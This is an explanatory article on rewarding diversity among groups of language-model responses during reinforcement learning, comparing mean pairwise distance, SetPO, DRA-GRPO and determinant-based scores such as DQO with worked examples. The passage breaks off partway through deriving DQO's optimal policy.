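# Rewarding groups of language model responses for diversity with embedding kernels: mean pairwise distance, determinants and the Vendi score

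## Why answers are scored as a group

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score is often a verifier reward, which comes from an automatic check of the final answer and is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt.

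This kind of training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Some remedies reward variety directly. Researchers sample several responses to the same prompt, convert each one into a vector, tabulate how similar the vectors are, and give a higher reward when they are less similar.

### How reward training narrows the answers

The narrowing is easy to see on a question with many good answers. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and then sampled it 100 times. After training on the reward alone, the model tended to name the same city over and over.

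On mathematics problems, the loss shows up when pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, is compared with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 20 passes over a set of competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But this fall doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. When the same researchers updated only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of its attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

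The loss of diversity also spreads to questions the model has not yet solved, where a wide search would help most. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct final answers a model produced over the course of training and the distinct final answers in an equal number of samples from the original model. The model in training produced fewer, even on questions where every attempt so far had been wrong. A verifier reward gives no direct signal on such questions, so the loss of diversity must have carried over from the solved ones.

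Part of the explanation is that standard training maximises the average reward. An average can't exceed its largest member, so there is always an optimal policy that gives the same top-scoring answer every time. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) start from this fact in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. If five proofs each earn a reward of 1, a policy that always repeats one of them scores the same as a policy that mixes all five.

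That shows only that nothing in the objective prevents collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supply a mechanism that drives it. In their simplified model the policy picks one outcome from a list, outcome i having probability p_i, and training follows the gradient of the average reward. Write a_i for the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Then the logarithm of the ratio p_i/p_j changes at the rate

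p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both correct answers, and the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. The more common answer increases its lead although it is no better, and the lead grows faster as it widens. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but among equally good answers it may take very long, because a shrinks towards zero as the probability of wrong answers falls.

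Most training runs also include a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declines continuously without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that diversity can collapse even with the penalty. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by e^10, or about 22,000. Responses with equal rewards keep their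 relative odds from the reference model, whatever β is.

This last point differs from the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, in which the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. Their analysis covers how probabilities change during training on reward alone, while the KL result describes the end point of training with a KL penalty. In both cases, a rare correct answer does not become more likely relative to a common one.

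### Novelty of one answer, variety of several

A grader who reads one response at a time can't detect that a model has collapsed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed model's outputs are good, so every measure of individual quality stays high, and the failure appears only in properties of the whole distribution. For example, "Visit Lisbon, for the light and the food" is a good recommendation, and the collapse is visible only when the model gives it a hundred times in a row.

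One could still try to reward each response separately, by its distance from a collection of other texts. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measures novelty this way to evaluate the creativity of AI agents on machine-learning tasks. It measures each attempt's distance to the nearest of the agent's earlier attempts, to their centre, or to all of them on average.

Distance to a fixed collection scores each response separately, so the argument about averages also applies when this distance is used as a training reward. The policy can get the highest possible reward by finding the answer furthest from the collection and repeating it. Every response then counts as highly novel, even though the group has no variety.

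If the collection grows to include the model's own past outputs, this optimum disappears, because a repeated answer becomes less novel. But the policy may then move from one answer to the next during training and still give only one at any given time. Song and colleagues therefore treat searching widely during training and producing varied output afterwards as separate but compatible goals. A bonus for answers that are rare in the training history ("historical exploration") helps the model find solutions and improves pass@1, but doesn't guarantee varied output from the finished model. A penalty for repeats within the current batch of samples is meant to produce that variety, though it doesn't necessarily widen the search during training.

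Some methods reward a response for differing from both stored earlier responses to the same prompt and the other responses in its group. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives each correct response a bonus of 1 minus its highest similarity to any of these responses. With this bonus alone, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 4.0 points of pass@1 and 4.2 points of pass@16 over ordinary training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that novelty bonuses can work, though this one depends partly on the group.

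An older remedy is to reward entropy, the policy's uncertainty about each next token (a word or piece of a word). Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* that entropy summed over a response favours long responses, whether or not they contain different solutions. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but the average still measures uncertainty about the next token, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SetPO* is a poor guide to whether complete responses differ in meaning.

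A set-level score is one number computed from all the responses in a group. To encourage diversity, it must depend on how the responses differ, so that the Lisbon recommendation adds a lot to the score when the other three responses name other cities and very little when they also name Lisbon. Scoring a group by the reward of its best response also uses the whole set, but GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues observe that with a single fixed reward function, always giving the same answer can still maximize this objective.

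### One training step

Set-level scores fit easily into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that already samples responses in groups. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of an earlier method, PPO, which trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of K responses to the same prompt. K was 64 in the original work, and Yao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both use 6. Each response i receives an advantage, the signed weight with which the update raises or lowers its probability:

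A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1, …, r_K) / (standard deviation of r_1, …, r_K).

If only the first of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero. Four correct proofs therefore have no effect on the policy, whether they are identical or all different.

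With a diversity reward, one step runs as follows.

1. The policy generates K responses to a prompt, independently of one another.
2. A separate encoder, which training leaves unchanged, turns each response into a vector.
3. A similarity function compares every pair of vectors and fills in a K by K table.
4. A formula condenses the table into one score for the group. The main candidates are the mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant and the Vendi score.
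5. A credit rule divides the score among the responses.
6. The credits join the ordinary rewards or advantages, and the update raises or lowers the probability of each response accordingly.

The fifth step is necessary because GRPO compares responses only with their own group. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that if every response receives the same bonus, the group's mean rises by the same amount and the bonus cancels. Li and colleagues instead score each response by subtracting the score of the group without it from the score of the full group. They multiply this difference by a constant and add it to the response's GRPO advantage.

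A toy problem with twelve kinds of answer, four of which earn a reward, illustrates the effect. Plain GRPO gradually concentrated on a single cluster of answers, while the version with diversity credits still covered the rewarded kinds late in training. The problem assigns each kind of answer its own vector from the start, so it tests the credit rule but not the encoder.

When each reward depends only on its own response, subtracting the group mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this no longer holds when rewards depend on the rest of the group.

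### From responses to a similarity matrix

A response's embedding is the vector that the encoder assigns to it, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. One can picture it as an arrow from a fixed point. Training makes the arrows of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Once every arrow is rescaled to length 1, the arrows differ only in direction.

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare embeddings. For arrows of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

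A kernel is a similarity function whose table of values for any group of responses is a positive semidefinite matrix. This table is called the similarity matrix S. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity of responses i and j, and the diagonal entries are all 1 because every response is fully similar to itself. The dot product is the simplest kernel, and Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues use it in most of their experiments.

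The consistency condition is that S must be positive semidefinite. This means that if we assign any number, positive or negative, to each of the K responses, multiply each entry of S by the numbers for its row and column, and add up the results, the total is never negative. A table of dot products always meets this condition because the total equals the squared length of the weighted sum of the embeddings, with the assigned numbers as weights. An arbitrary table may not. For example, someone might judge responses 1 and 2 identical (similarity 1), and 2 and 3 identical, but find nothing in common between 1 and 3 (similarity 0). Assigning the numbers 1, −1 and 1 then gives a total of −1, so no three embeddings could produce this table.

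The eigenvalues of S describe how the group spreads over different directions. Each direction has a total, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the shadows that the K arrows cast on it. The largest eigenvalue is the largest total for any direction. The next eigenvalue is the largest total among directions at right angles to the first, and so on until there are K eigenvalues. None can be negative, since they are sums of squares. They add up to K because each arrow has length 1, so by Pythagoras its squared shadows along these directions add up to 1. The same holds for other kernels with ones on the diagonal, with arrows in a different space.

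If all K responses are identical, their embeddings lie along one direction, so one eigenvalue is K and the rest are 0. If the embeddings are all orthogonal to one another, each lies along its own direction and every eigenvalue is 1. Real groups fall between these two extremes.

### Two groups of four

Two idealised groups with K = 4 are examples of the cases in between. In group A, the policy gives two different answers twice each, and the embeddings of those two answers are orthogonal. In group B, all four answers differ, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1/3.

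| Row of S | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Response 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Response 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1/3 |
| Response 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The eigenvalues of group A follow from the projections of its responses. Responses 1 and 2 lie along one direction and contribute 1 each, giving an eigenvalue of 2. Responses 3 and 4 do the same along another direction, and the remaining two eigenvalues are 0.

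In group B, the four arrows all lean towards the direction of their sum. Each arrow's projection onto that direction has squared length 1/2, and the four together give the eigenvalue 2. The remaining 2 units are spread evenly over three other directions, which gives each an eigenvalue of 2/3. For example, group A might be Lisbon, Lisbon, Kyoto, Kyoto, and group B four different cities with partly overlapping reasons to visit, although real embeddings of travel advice would hardly ever be orthogonal. Half of group A's samples are copies, but its two distinct answers have nothing in common, while group B has four distinct answers that all overlap with each other. Which group counts as more varied depends on the formula that turns S into a single number.

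## Average distance between answers

The simplest way to turn the similarity matrix S into one number is to average over pairs. The cosine distance between two responses is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2. The mean pairwise distance of a group is

D = average of (1 − S_ij) over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of responses i and j.

Group A has two unrelated answers, each given twice, which makes six pairs. Two of the pairs are copies at distance 0 and four are at distance 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.667. In group B, all six pairs are at distance 2/3, so it gets the same score of 0.667 even though it has four distinct answers instead of two.

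Researchers use this average both to measure diversity and to reward it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether a different first word leads to a different continuation. Rewards based on the average differ in detail. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) cap each distance at 1 and, in one baseline, multiply each response's mean distance from its group by a quality score. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which concerns a model that rewrites training data, halves the distances to run from 0 to 1 and counts only rewrites that still fit the task.

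### What the average gets right

Mean pairwise distance takes little compute, and most of that is spent running the encoder. Once the encoder has produced the embeddings, a group of six responses needs only 15 dot products.

The expected mean pairwise distance doesn't depend on the group size. The K responses are independent samples from the same policy, so every pair has the same expected distance, and averaging over more pairs only reduces the noise. Suppose a policy gives two unrelated answers, at distance 1 from each other, with probability 1/2 each. With K = 2, the samples differ half the time, so the expected score is 0.5. With K = 4, the samples split 4–0 with probability 1/8 (score 0), 3–1 with probability 1/2 (score 0.5) and 2–2 with probability 3/8 (score 0.667), so the expected score is again 0.5.

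When distinct answers are all unrelated, the average distance rises with the number of distinct answers. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over n such answers has an expected score of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two answers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The gains shrink quickly, and going from ten answers to a hundred adds only 0.09.

Average distance becomes a less reliable measure of diversity when some pairs of answers are more closely related than others. For unit embeddings, the expected score equals 1 minus the squared length of the policy's mean embedding. The score depends on nothing else about the distribution, so a policy can score high with very few answers if their embeddings point in sufficiently different directions.

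### The clustering objection

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, stated the standard objection to average distance. They trained populations of agents, many of them simulated robots, and wanted the agents to behave differently from one another. If the agents fall into a few clusters and behave almost identically within each cluster, moving the clusters further apart can raise the average distance without limit, while the number of different behaviours stays the same.

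Their smallest example represents each agent's behaviour as a point in the plane. Five behaviours are equally good: the four corners of a square, at (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its centre, at (0, 0). If five agents cover all five, the pairwise distances add up to 19.3. If the agent at the centre instead copies the one at (1, 1), the total rises to 20.5. A reward for average distance would therefore favour the group with the copy.

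Cosine distance is bounded, so clusters of responses can't move apart indefinitely, but mean pairwise distance still favors extremes. For example, suppose the embeddings of travel recommendations lie along a quarter circle, from wholly practical at one end to wholly poetic at the other. Four responses spaced evenly along it, 30 degrees apart, have a mean distance of 0.40. Two identical responses at each end have a mean distance of 0.667, because four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and the other two are at distance 0. A language model samples responses independently, so it can't guarantee two at each end, but it can give each end a probability of 1/2. The expected score is then 0.5, compared with 0.19 for a policy that covers the whole arc evenly.

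Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, found the same behaviour in recommender systems, where average distance is a popular criterion for choosing a varied list of films or products. In one test they scattered 1,000 random points in an ellipse and selected up to 128 of them, each time adding the point that gave the highest average distance. The selection took points from the two ends and none from the middle. They then divided the smallest distance between any two selected points by the smallest distance in a selection that maximised it directly. This ratio averaged 0.04, compared with 0.19 for points picked at random. Real data on films and magazine subscriptions gave higher ratios, but none above about 0.42.

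They also tried a distance that levels off, so that moving two distant points further apart adds little to it. This helped only partly, raising the ratio on the ellipse from 0.04 to 0.27.

These experiments select items from a fixed pool or train separate agents, so they don't establish how often a language model's answers would split into clusters. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares a language model trained on pairwise cosine distance with one trained on a custom reward for several kinds of variety. The distance-trained model wrote stories that were further apart in meaning than those of any other variant, but their variety in tone and style fell substantially. Its average across all the kinds of variety ended lower than it was at the start of this stage of training. The model trained on the custom reward reached comparable distances in meaning, although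 they weren't directly rewarded. These results don't show whether the distance-trained stories formed clusters.

### SetPO and the crowding of each response

SetPO, the method of Li and colleagues, first asks how crowded the surroundings of each response are. It replaces negative cosine similarities with 0 and computes each response's local mass, its mean similarity to the rest of the group:

m_i = average of S_ij over the other K − 1 responses.

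The group's score is the average of g(m_i), where

g(x) = −log(1 + x).

If g(x) were 1 − x, this would be the mean pairwise distance, except for the treatment of negative similarities. Because g is logarithmic, its slope is −1/(1 + x), which is −1 when a response has no similar neighbours and −1/2 when all the others are copies of it. A small increase in similarity therefore lowers g up to twice as much for an isolated response as for a crowded one. Li and colleagues chose this shape to protect the most unusual responses.

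As a side effect, SetPO gives higher scores, among groups with the same mean distance, to those in which some responses are much more similar to the rest than others are. This happens because the negative logarithm is convex, so for a given mean input, its average is higher when the inputs are unequal. For example, three copies of one answer plus one unrelated answer have a mean distance of 0.5, and so do four different answers with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair. SetPO scores the first group at −0.383 and the second at −0.405. This may help to preserve a rare answer, but it is strange to rate the group with three copies as more varied.

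The score from Li and colleagues depends on S only through each response's average similarity, so the clustering objection still applies, although they contrast the score with methods based on pairwise separation. Groups A and B tie again because every response in both has a local mass of 1/3. On the quarter circle, two copies at each end score −0.29, higher than the −0.47 for four evenly spaced responses. Because g is curved, the expected score also depends slightly on K, a small disadvantage compared with the plain average.

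Write s_i for SetPO's credit to response i, the full group's score minus the score without that response. Li and colleagues prove that it falls whenever response i becomes more similar to any other response t:

∂s_i/∂S_it = (g′(m_i) + g′(m_t)) / (K(K − 1)) < 0.

Changing the similarity S_it changes only the score of the full group, because the group without i doesn't contain it. In the full group's score, S_it appears in two local masses, m_i and m_t, with weight 1/(K − 1) in each, and averaging over the group gives the factor 1/K. Both slopes are negative because g is decreasing.

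Another theorem shows that one response receives more credit than another in the same group if it is no more similar to any of the remaining responses and less similar to at least one. Li and colleagues also derive how the diversity of the whole policy changes when a response becomes slightly more likely. The change depends on how unusual the response is and how much it crowds the responses near it.

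The two results about credit hold for any decreasing g, so they also hold for plain mean pairwise distance. They show that a response loses credit when it moves closer to another one, but not that the group will spread over more than two clusters.

### SetPO's training runs

Li and colleagues trained two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, with six responses per prompt. They added SetPO to GRPO and to two related methods, GSPO and DAPO. GSPO limits the size of updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. DAPO also changes the limits on updates, and skips groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

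| Model | Training method | Without SetPO | With SetPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 43.4 | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.5B | GSPO | 43.2 | 45.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.5B | DAPO | 44.7 | 46.7 | 2.0 |
| 7B | GRPO | 47.2 | 52.8 | 5.6 |
| 7B | GSPO | 48.4 | 51.1 | 2.7 |
| 7B | DAPO | 51.5 | 53.8 | 2.3 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores and differ from the published ones in two places. Li and colleagues report 51.7 for DAPO at 7B, which would make the gain 2.1, and 45.2 for SetPO with GSPO at 1.5B. They also report a gain of 8.2 points over GRPO at 7B on AIME24, a set of competition problems, but the scores are 15.4 and 21.6, a gain of 6.2.

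SetPO helped in all six comparisons, and each result averages five random seeds, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gains. The improvement is largest over GRPO, the weakest method at 7B. DAPO without SetPO scores 4.3 points higher than GRPO at that size, so other methods may be able to provide part of the gain that SetPO adds to GRPO.

The size of the credits suggests that the improvement over GRPO comes mainly from groups in which all the responses are correct or all are wrong. Li and colleagues multiplied the credits by 0.05 in those runs, so in a group of five identical answers and one unrelated answer, the unrelated answer's credit of about 0.20 adds 0.01 to its advantage. If half the group is correct, the ordinary advantages are 1 and −1, and an extra 0.01 hardly matters. But when all six responses are correct, or all six are wrong, the ordinary advantages are zero and the diversity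 credit is the only reward signal. Such groups should be common for a model that solves around 90% of GSM8K. DAPO discards them, which may be why SetPO improves it less, even though the credits have a weight of 0.2 there. This explanation follows from the formulas and still needs to be tested by experiment.

A second set of runs tested variety more directly with the Countdown task, in which a model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With seven responses per prompt in training, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO found at least two distinct correct solutions to 351 problems, and adding SetPO raised this to 415. On those problems, the average number of distinct solutions rose from 2.3 to 3.5. Training with three responses per prompt gave similar increases, from 321 to 403 problems and from 2.1 to 3.2 solutions.

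Some of these solutions may differ very little. Li and colleagues illustrate the variety with seven expressions that make 63 from 54, 24, 21 and 3. Three are forms of 54 + (24 − 21) × 3, and the other four put the terms of 54/3 + 24 + 21 in different orders. Counting such rearrangements as distinct would overstate the number of strategies.

The largest model Li and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5-32B, on harder mathematics problems. SetPO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks they report, by almost 5 points of pass@1 on AIME24 and AIME25, and it stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. They also compared a SetPO-trained model with the model it was trained from on AIME24, and the trained model did better even with 256 attempts per problem. SetPO's extra computation added less than 10% to training time.

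### DRA-GRPO and the discount for similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, also use each response's similarity to the rest of its group, but they divide by it. They replace the reward R_i with

R_i / (1 + sum of S_ij over all other responses j).

The 1 is the response's similarity to itself, so the denominator is the sum of row i of the similarity matrix. GRPO then computes advantages from the adjusted rewards as usual. With a verifier reward, a wrong answer gets 0 no matter how unusual it is. A correct answer loses reward for resembling any other response, including a wrong one.

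This discount can be much stronger than SetPO's bonus. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, but three are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them. Their adjusted rewards are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.58 for each of the three copies and 1.73 for the fourth response, the same as if the copies were wrong and only the fourth response were right.

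Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify dividing by the sum of similarities as inverse propensity scoring, which weights each observation by one over its chance of being sampled. If that sum measured how likely the policy was to produce a given kind of response, common and rare correct solutions would have equal influence on the update.

Cosine similarity measures this poorly. Suppose group A gains a fifth response halfway between its two answers, at 45 degrees to both. It is the only response of its kind, but its similarities sum to 3.83, counting itself, while those of each copy sum to 2.71. If all five are correct, the new response gets an adjusted reward of 0.26 and each copy gets 0.37. The formula gives the new response less because it is fairly similar to all the others, so the clustering objection also applies to the reward of a single response.

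In the main experiments, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 problems with K = 6. Their method raised average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% with GRPO to 56.7%. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it raised the average from 56.0% to 58.2%. The gains over GRPO and Dr. GRPO were 1.5 and 1.6 points with a different encoder, and 0.9 and 0.8 points on the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

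The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because two of the benchmarks are very small. The gain over GRPO is two more correct answers on AIME24 (11 instead of 9 out of 30), one more on AMC23 (30 instead of 29 out of 40) and one more on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Scores on the other two benchmarks didn't change. Four extra correct answers in a single comparison could easily be due to chance, although the gains are in the same direction in every setting.

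Chen, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the sum of similarities with a determinant-based measure, which can detect redundancy that averages miss. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, reaching 56.8% with GRPO and 58.0% with Dr. GRPO. They give speed as a reason to prefer the sum, which took about 44 microseconds per prompt, compared with 1,574 for the determinant. At K = 6 this difference hardly matters, because the determinant would take less than 0.2 seconds for a hundred prompts, in a training step of about 84 seconds. The accuracy differences are too small to show which score is better, so they don't settle the clustering objection.

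## Determinants and the volume a group spans

Parker-Holder and colleagues answered their own objection to average distance by replacing the average with a determinant, a number calculated from all the entries of a square matrix together. For two responses, the determinant of the similarity matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

det S = 1 × 1 − S_12 × S_12 = 1 − S_12².

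The determinant for two embeddings is 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are identical. It is also 0 when they point in opposite directions, because they then lie on one line. Cosine distance, by contrast, reaches its maximum of 2 when they are opposite.

Two arrows of length 1 with an angle θ between them form two sides of a parallelogram with area sin θ. Since S_12 = cos θ, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ, the square of that area. At 30 degrees, the area is 0.5 and the determinant is 0.25.

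With three arrows, the parallelogram becomes a slanted box, and the determinant is its squared volume. The same holds for K arrows in higher dimensions. If the box is built one arrow at a time, each new arrow multiplies the squared volume by the squared length of its part at right angles to all the earlier arrows. In group B, where every pair has a similarity of 1/3, the factors are 1, 8/9, 5/6 and 4/5, so det S = 0.593. In group A, the second copy of Lisbon has no part at right angles to the first, so the box is flat and det S = 0. The determinant is also the product of the eigenvalues, which is 2 × (2/3)³ = 0.593 for group B and 2 × 2 × 0 × 0 = 0 for group A.

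So the determinant distinguishes the two groups that have the same mean pairwise distance. But it gives group A, which contains two unrelated answers, the same score as four copies of one answer.

### Determinantal point processes

Language model researchers borrowed the determinant from probability theory. A determinantal point process randomly chooses a subset of items so that similar items seldom appear together. Physicists introduced these processes to describe fermions, particles that can't share a state. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) presented them to computer scientists as a tool for tasks such as choosing varied search results or picking sentences for a summary.

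Work on language models uses a version called the L-ensemble. It starts from a positive semidefinite matrix L that holds the similarity of every pair of items in the pool. The probability of choosing exactly the subset A is

P(A) = det(L_A) / det(L + I),

where L_A keeps only the rows and columns of the items in A, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, because the determinants of all possible subsets, with 1 for the empty one, sum to det(L + I).

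Suppose the pool contains only Lisbon and Porto, with a similarity of 0.9. The determinants are 1 for the empty set, 1 for each city alone and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for the pair, for a total of 3.19. The process chooses both cities with probability 0.19/3.19, or 6%. If their similarity were 0, the probability would be 25%, the same as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether to include each city.

Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, point out that this repulsion holds in general, so choosing one item can never make another more likely. They also introduced a version of the process that always chooses a fixed number of items, again with probabilities proportional to determinants, and compared it with human judgment. People looked at five image search results and chose which of two further images was less similar to those five. The fixed-size version, with a learned mixture of similarity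 measures, matched their choices significantly better than a standard heuristic for varied search results.

The matrix L can also represent quality by giving better items longer arrows. A longer arrow increases the volume of every box that includes it, so a set can have a high probability because its items are good, because they differ, or both. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, a 2026 method for training reasoning models, starts from the same construction.

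### From the determinant to a usable score

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues built the determinant into a training method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which they published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They start from log det S, but this has no lower limit. Two responses with a similarity of 0.99 score −3.9, two with a similarity of 0.999 score −6.2, and two identical ones score minus infinity. A single near-duplicate could outweigh everything else in an update. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix before taking the determinant, which amounts to a ridge of 1. The log-determinant score is then

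log det(S + I) = sum of log(1 + λ) over all eigenvalues λ of S.

Adding the identity matrix I raises every eigenvalue by 1, so no factor of the determinant can be zero. Two identical responses then score log 3 ≈ 1.10, and two unrelated ones score log 4 ≈ 1.39.

| Group of four responses | Eigenvalues of S | det S | log det(S + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
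| Three copies and one unrelated answer | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Group A: two unrelated answers, twice each | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Group B: four answers, all similarities 1/3 | 2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.593 | 2.63 |
| Four unrelated answers | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

Group A now scores higher than a collapsed group because det(S + I) equals the sum of the determinants of all subgroups. Group A's full box is flat and adds 0, but four of its six pairs have a squared area of 1. The four single responses and the empty set also add 1 each, so the sum is 9 and the score is log 9 = 2.20.

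The logarithm gives the score diminishing returns. Raising an eigenvalue from 0 to 1 adds log 2 = 0.69, from 1 to 2 adds 0.41, and from 2 to 3 adds 0.29. If a group consists of unrelated answers that occur n_1, n_2, … times, the score is log(1 + n_1) + log(1 + n_2) + …, so a new answer always adds more than another copy of an old one. SetPO oddly ranks three copies and an outlier above four different answers with similarities of 0.5, but this score reverses that order, giving the first group 2.08 and the second 2.47.

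Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues state that the score lies between 0 and K, but the range is much narrower for embeddings of length 1. The eigenvalues then add up to K, so the sum of logarithms is largest when they are all 1, which gives K log 2, and smallest when one of them is K, which gives log(1 + K). With K = 4, the score runs from 1.61 to 2.77. This matters for choosing the weight of the diversity term, because going from complete collapse to four unrelated answers raises the score by only 1.16.

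### Clusters when directions run out

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prefer the determinant to mean pairwise distance because det S approaches zero when responses form tight clusters, however far apart the clusters are. This resolves the clustering objection only if the responses could spread into more directions.

The travel recommendations that range along a quarter circle from practical to poetic all lie in one plane, so at most two eigenvalues are above zero and det S is 0 for any group of four. A group with two identical responses at each end has nonzero eigenvalues of 2 and 2 and a log-determinant score of 2.20. A group of four responses spaced evenly along the arc has nonzero eigenvalues of 2.87 and 1.13 and a score of 2.11. The log-determinant score therefore ranks the two clusters higher, as mean distance does, but by a smaller margin.

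With the dot product as the kernel, the determinant depends on how evenly a group fills the available directions, and an answer halfway between two others adds no new direction. Text encoders produce vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so four responses to an open question usually span four directions. This weakness is more likely to appear where the answers differ mainly along one scale, such as from formal to casual.

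### One DQO update

DQO's objective for a group of K responses to a prompt is

expected value of [r(y_1) + … + r(y_K) + α log det S] − β × KL penalty,

where r(y) is the reward of response y, α is the weight of diversity and β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, S + I takes the place of S.

An update follows the usual steps for a diversity reward, with four responses per prompt in the main experiments and a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A reward model scores each complete response, and the score is divided by a typical maximum so that it has about the same scale as the diversity term. Each response i then receives

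r(y_i) + α × [log det(S + I) − log det(S_−i + I)],

where S_−i is the similarity matrix without response i. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO or GRPO, uses this in place of the plain reward.

The subtraction turns the group's score into leave-one-out credit. In a group with three copies of Lisbon and one Kyoto, the full score is log 8. Without Kyoto it is log 4, so Kyoto's credit is log 2 = 0.69. Without one of the Lisbons it is log 6, so each Lisbon's credit is 0.29. If every response received the full score instead, a large term common to all the responses would make the gradient noisy. Subtracting S_−i doesn't change the average gradient, because S_−i depends only on the other responses, which the policy samples independently of response i.

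Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the credit lies between 0 and log(1 + K), and conclude that training stays stable for large groups because this upper bound grows slowly. In fact, the credit never exceeds log 2 for any group size, because adding a response multiplies det(S + I) by at most the new diagonal entry, which is 2. This constant limit supports their conclusion more strongly than their own bound does. The credit is smallest when all the responses are identical, where it equals log(1 + 1/K). For K = 4, it therefore lies between 0.22 and 0.69.

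The computation adds little time to training. An average training step on mathematics problems took 36.2 seconds with DQO and 36.8 with GRPO. The largest increase was on story writing, from 21.0 seconds with GRPO to 22.5 with DQO.

### The policy that DQO is supposed to reach

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also describe the best possible policy under the objective. They apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to a whole group, with a penalty that also covers the whole group. This gives

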